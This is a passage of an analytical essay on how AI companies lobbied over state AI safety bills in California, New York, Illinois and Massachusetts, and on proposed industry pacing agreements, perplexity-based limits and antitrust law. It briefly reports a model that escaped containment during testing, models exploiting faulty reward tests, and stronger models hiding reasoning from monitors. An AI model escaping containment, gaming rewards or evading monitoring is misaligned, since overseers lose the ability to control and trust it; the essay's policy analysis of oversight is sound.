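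In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the EU code, so under the proposal it would not have had to meet a separate set of rules.

Google and Meta are members of CCIA, one of the associations that asked for changes to SB 53. Meta, speaking for itself, called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation. A company that lobbies through an association can oppose a popular bill without being named as an opponent, so lists of supporters and opponents don't fully show what a company wants.

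Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, which Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, disputed. In December, after Governor Hochul had replaced much of the text with California's wording, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law. An early version of the bill required audits, but legislators removed the requirement because of industry opposition, according to a Transformer article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

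### The liability bills in Illinois

In early 2026, Illinois legislators considered opposing proposals on who should pay if AI causes a catastrophe. SB 3444 would have shielded a frontier developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would have lost this protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or failed to publish safety plans and reports.

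The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) names Senator Bill Cunningham as the sponsor, the Illinois term for the legislator who introduces a bill. The idea came from OpenAI, according to Cutinello (2026) in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. The bill's text supports this, since a developer could qualify by following the EU's safety requirements or making an agreement with a federal agency, the same two options that OpenAI had suggested to Newsom. Researchers who use process tracing look for distinctive matches like this one.

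Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Liability experts also criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable for harm whether or not they were at fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get almost complete protection in exchange for a very weak duty.

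Ball (2025) makes a more serious case for limiting liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model if they submit to oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. SB 3444 offered broader protection and, according to Munis, had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

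Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for chatbots that harm children. It covered chatbot providers with at least $25 million in annual revenue, compared with the $500 million threshold for frontier developers.

By May OpenAI had changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a common national approach, and had been "silent" on the shield. That explanation is hard to accept if OpenAI initiated the bill. OpenAI may have asked for more than it expected to get, which is common in bargaining, or it may have backed down because of the criticism.

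OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, the bill that became the state's audit law. Anthropic had been the first AI laboratory to endorse it, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Both companies now supported the kind of audit that industry opposition had removed from New York's bill a year earlier.

OpenAI also had a reason to like the new law's wording. It wants the three matching state laws to be the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

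### The next dispute, in Massachusetts

The two companies split again within weeks. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require outside evaluations of frontier models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would judge for themselves whether a model could cause a catastrophe, whereas auditors in Illinois only check whether a developer follows its own framework. The evaluators would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

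Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the country's clearest and strongest AI legislation. Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart.

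In August, OpenAI wrote to legislators recommending an annual audit requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. It offered this as the moderate alternative to the Massachusetts bill, which a committee of both chambers was still considering in early September. The Illinois bill that OpenAI preferred in April had included no audits, so advocates of audits had gained ground even if the Massachusetts bill failed.

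Anthropic also campaigned publicly for the proposal. In the week of the Senate debate, it released a poll it had sponsored, in which 65% of people were more concerned about AI's dangers and 16% were more excited about its benefits (State House News Service, *Poll*, 2026). In the autumn, State Senator Barry Finegold argued for state safeguards at an Axios event. A photograph in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Anthropic's logo on the stage.

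### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was largely responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports another accusation, that Anthropic had hired Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for President Biden's AI policies.

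Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption is good evidence against the claim about start-ups. In the worked example, the large developer gained only because smaller competitors had to pay too. Developers below California's revenue threshold have much lighter duties, and few start-ups can afford enough computing to fall under the law at all.

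But Anthropic wasn't mainly responsible for the $500 million revenue threshold. In July 2025 it proposed a threshold of around $100 million in revenue, or around $1 billion in spending on research or capital. The spending test could have covered well-funded young laboratories, which are among the most likely future competitors. According to the committee's analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold to satisfy the bill's opponents.

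The exemption may also shrink over time. Ball points out that a fixed computing threshold will cover more models, and then smaller companies, as the technology advances. The revenue test slows this, but a growing company will eventually reach $500 million in revenue.

Other evidence fits a different version of the charge, in which Anthropic supports rules that cost it less than they cost its large competitors. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company could want a law that holds competitors to the same practices because it worries about safety or only because it wants to protect its market position.

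The child-safety provisions in SB 3261 fit this version best. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers and doesn't allow children to use its chatbot. OpenAI has far more consumers and faces lawsuits over harm to young people. Liability for harm to children would therefore cost OpenAI much more.

Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is harder to explain by self-interest, because the bill's liability shield would have protected it too. Anthropic may have thought liability would hurt its competitors more because they were more likely to cause a catastrophe. But a single lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt any of these companies, so a company interested only in profit would probably have accepted the protection.

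Google's opposition in Massachusetts also counts against a simple account of regulatory capture, in which large companies support whatever burdens smaller competitors. Regular evaluations are largely a fixed cost, which Google can spread over much higher revenue than Anthropic can, so on that account Google should have been the strongest supporter. Its opposition suggests that companies worry more about delays and unfavourable findings than about evaluators' fees.

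SB 53 counts as regulatory capture only if the public also loses, and the law's published safety plans and incident reports plausibly help the public, whoever lobbied for them. The more relevant complaint is that the law left out audits and other protections. However, the evidence links those cuts to the bill's opponents, and Anthropic endorsed the bill that was left after them.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 better supports the critics' case. After the text leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices at their request. The draft would override some state laws and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He argued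 that officials should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, and that requiring them to go to court first put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety.

Mowshowitz also objected that the draft kept California's high thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the Hugging Face attack did not reach. This objection is weaker because the draft separately required developers to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems. The draft would also have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws and was considering stricter reporting rules.

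### What advocates gain and lose

Support from an AI company can make a bill look practical. At an April hearing in Illinois, TechNet's representative warned that the state could become a "compliance outlier" and that companies might stop operating there. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for SB 315 made that warning much less believable. A developer can also tell legislators how much an evaluation costs, how long it takes and which wording a company could easily evade.

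A developer that allies with advocates can also limit what a bill demands. Suppose the strictness of possible laws runs from 0 (no rules) to 10. Advocates want 8, most companies want 0, and one developer will endorse anything up to 5 because it already does most of what such a law would require. If no bill can pass without support from at least one developer, the alliance raises the result from 0 to 5, which is still below the 8 advocates want.

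Suppose an accident makes legislators willing to pass a 7 without any company's support. The developer's endorsement of 5 could then weaken the law, because cautious legislators can vote for 5 and say that even a safety-minded company considers it enough. Mowshowitz made a similar objection to Anthropic's draft, arguing that it offered an old compromise after the Hugging Face attack had strengthened the case for acting.

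Anthropic has sometimes supported bills that go beyond existing practice. It backed the Massachusetts text, which went further than any state law. That text still left out some of what advocates want. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) quotes a call for an official with the power to block unsafe behaviour. No state bill then provided for such an official.

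Advocates can also come to look like agents of the companies they side with. The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project backed the same Massachusetts text as Anthropic, a major donor to Public First. The Campaign Legal Center treats OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of a single "Big AI" effort to buy influence, and adds both sides' donors together to reach a total of more than $180 million. The combined total obscures that much of the money paid for opposing campaigns, but it shows why a legislator might doubt the independence of a group funded by a developer.

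A group can answer this suspicion by publishing its funding and its original demands, including those its company ally rejects. If it keeps pressing for those demands after the company has endorsed a weaker text, outsiders have some evidence of its independence. Groups that take no company money can show their independence more easily, but they may have less to spend and less access to technical information.

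### Rivalry with China

Companies also argue that strict American rules would help China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws, and warned that burdensome rules could help Chinese competitors catch up. DuPont had a similar concern about European producers in 1986. In the worked example, a foreign developer that was not subject to the evaluations could keep the price at $10, and both American companies would lose $30 million.

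How much a rule helps China depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan costs little compared with training a frontier model. A rule that delayed every release by several months could matter much more, especially for models that find and repair security flaws. The argument about China is therefore stronger against the Massachusetts evaluations than against SB 53, though OpenAI would still have to show that evaluators could not work alongside its own testing.

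The state laws also don't exempt foreign companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing power it uses, wherever it is based. But California would find it hard to enforce the law against a Chinese developer with no American office, particularly if anyone could download its model. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Governments could similarly restrict the sale of AI services, but they would struggle to stop people from copying a model that was already public.

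Anthropic uses competition with China to argue for chip export controls instead. Pigman reports that Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China, while the Trump administration wanted to allow the sales. A ban would also benefit Anthropic by raising Chinese developers' costs. If the ban preserved an American lead, it would weaken the argument that developers have no time for safety rules. But American companies might use the lead to release products faster, unless a law or an agreement among them prevented this.

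## Limits that AI companies propose to one another

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company in that position may want a limit on AI development, but only if its rivals accept it too.

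### When a promise holds

Suppose companies A and B have agreed to limit how capable their next models can be. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second, that combine profit with each company's wish to avoid a catastrophe.

| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A exceeds it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B both prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 points each, to a race, worth 1 each. But whatever B does, A gains a point by exceeding the agreed limit (4 instead of 3 if B keeps to it, 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't). B faces the same choice, so if neither can see what the other is doing, both will exceed the limit.

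A company that is more worried about accidents might value being the only one to exceed the limit at 2 instead of 4. If *p* is the chance that its rival keeps the limit, keeping it is worth 3*p* on average and exceeding it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so keeping it is better if *p* is above one half. Two such companies could still end up racing if each doubts that the other will keep the limit.

Verification can make the promise hold even with the payoffs in the table. Suppose an inspector has a chance *d* of catching a violation early enough for the rival to drop the limit as well, which leaves both companies with 1. The average value of cheating is then:

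4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*

This is no more than 3, the value of keeping the promise, if *d* is at least one in three. A fine worth 3 points would lower that threshold to one in six. Catching the violation late would deter the company much less, because it would already have its lead.

Some companies make their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same.

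Companies sometimes slow down alone. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next base model by at least six weeks. He also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Because rivals can't verify the delay, it gives them little reason to slow down too.

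The agreement also has to survive competition from companies that never joined it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, competition from China is a weaker reason to reject a limit than companies often suggest.

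### From pledges to legal duties

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights. Nine more companies had joined by mid-2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that 16 companies signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

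According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, developers use their published frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create biological weapons. California, New York and Illinois have since required large developers to publish a framework.

Compliance with the voluntary versions was uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but said little about it would score badly, so the figures measure openness at least as much as conduct.

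Campaigners and legislators have also accused companies of breaking their commitments. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians said that Google DeepMind had violated the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests. Google, which had published a report some weeks after the release, said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text calls for transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, so both sides could defend their reading.

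The watchdog group The Midas Project criticized xAI for missing its own deadline. xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months.

### Do voluntary standards delay regulation or prepare it?

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety work to influence how governments regulate them. They describe two ways to do this. Companies can use techniques such as encryption and synthetic data to place their data processing outside existing rules. They can also present evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases as answers to safety concerns, which steers regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The techniques may have this effect even if they work as advertised.

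Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*.

The main reply is that voluntary practice gives legislators wording that companies have already tried. SB 53 supports this. It adopted the published frameworks and required large developers to publish their report on a new frontier model no later than its release, which fixed a weakness that the Gemini dispute had exposed.

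But SB 53 lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its main policy. The compliance framework may therefore become a minimum that has little effect on a company's decisions.

Yew and Judge's argument is compatible with this reply, because a voluntary standard can delay a law for several years and then supply its text. Whether this is regulatory capture depends on whether a company that promotes the voluntary version also opposes the binding one.

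### Perplexity as a speed limit

Long before OpenAI's current proposal, its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the idea of a joint limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. It also called for an international authority with the power to inspect and audit developers.

The idea returned after the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing a three-step plan. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises the steps as placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and then extending the limits worldwide. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day.

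Later that month, Altman wrote that the existing safety frameworks were no longer enough because they had focused mainly on the release of finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The Hugging Face attack, however, happened during testing.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the call for AI red lines, proposed a way to measure progress towards a limit. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out the idea. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next one. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

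log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

OpenAI tests how well its models predict its own internal code, and a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, and he expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

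Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects that method to work less well as models improve. He did not suggest a number or a date for the first limit.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years. At the new rate it would take less than five months, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit in that range.

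Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 post, theirs did not say who would inspect the companies.

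### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores over time and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with basing a limit on the proposed measure, which he called *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well.

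The first problem is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect improvements from the second stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
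| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model, while a limit set at a capability score of 140 would have stopped o3 but allowed GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. His third was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A model rewarded by a faulty test may learn to exploit the test instead of doing the task.

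Pachocki had already conceded the first point when he listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure and proposed using it alongside others. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about how heavily to weigh loss. Kaplan would also track the abilities of finished models, how well they evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would have outside auditors work inside the companies.

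Kaplan acknowledged that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. This supports limiting pretraining. If he is right, pretraining loss may be a useful warning that a model is getting harder to supervise, even if it is a poor measure of what the model can do. Difficulty of supervision is the problem OpenAI wants the first limit to address.

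The gaming problem is harder to solve. In the payoff example, a promise held only if an inspector was likely enough to catch violations. If a company can change its score without changing its model, the chance of catching a violation falls, even if the inspector is honest.

### Whom each measure would slow down

A limit on loss mostly restricts companies that improve their models through pretraining, while a limit on what finished models can do restricts the company with the best one. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. A limit just below that loss would hardly have affected OpenAI during those years, although its models improved greatly.

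In 2026, however, OpenAI's loss began falling quickly, so a limit now could stop OpenAI early. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI chose the measure to hold back competitors. But a leading company can still gain from a limit that takes effect just after it has trained a model that its rivals may not match.

Technical details could also favour one developer. The score is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to −800 for each of two models. If one model divides the passage into 800 tokens and the other into 1,000, their scores are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predicted the passage equally well. Negotiators could fix this by averaging over characters instead.

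Choosing the test text is harder, because a developer that trains on more code will probably do better on OpenAI's codebase than one that concentrates on other material, and so reach the limit sooner. Microsoft's AI chief has said that the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

A fixed threshold for training compute, the measure already used in law, can miss models that legislators meant to cover as companies learn to train better models with less computing. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models would fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, even though a leading developer made them. Loss would at least reflect such efficiency gains when they come from pretraining.

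### When a joint limit breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most restraints under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Some agreements, including price fixing, are illegal *per se*, so courts don't consider their benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that if the court found no other purpose, the safety motive would probably not make the agreement legal.

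Companies would face much less legal risk if they agreed to fund safety research together but each set its own timetable. But this agreement would leave out the mutual promise that makes restraint worthwhile for each company in the payoff table.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

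Several current and former officials said that companies didn't need an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said much the same about the safety talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been holding for several weeks. But these statements mostly concern cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the usual model, a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Companies may therefore be allowed to share test results but still risk violating antitrust law if they agree on a maximum perplexity score.

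On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a private plaintiff filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*). Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but its answer would not prevent private lawsuits like this one.

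A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with one another. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby jointly for a law, even if the law would reduce competition.

Critiques such as *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argue that such rules would protect incumbents by raising their rivals' costs. But a cap on the most advanced models would at first hold back the leading companies while smaller ones caught up. The criticism applies better to the safeguards and audits a company would need to go beyond the cap.

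### What outsiders have contributed

The companies have conducted much of this exchange through public essays, so anyone can comment on the proposals. It is unclear whether campaign groups or unions have taken part in the private talks. The three state lawmakers who called for a joint framework in September wanted outside verification, which is also the first step Amodei proposes, though this similarity doesn't show who influenced whom.

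Outside researchers have had a more definite role in checking the companies' claims. Cotra and Denain of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, published their analysis two days after OpenAI released its data. Amodei cited METR as an example of an organisation that could supply evaluators with employee-level access. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to admitting such evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture may hesitate to report a violation if doing so could put that contract at risk.

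Other critics object to companies setting the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei partly accepts this objection in his second essay, of 30 November. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and asks for a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas. He also wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.

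A waiting period may be easier to verify than a perplexity limit, because an evaluator inside the company could check when training ended and who used the model afterwards. But Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety research, and the company decides what qualifies. Advocates who want the rule to be effective would need to get a definition of safety research into the law.
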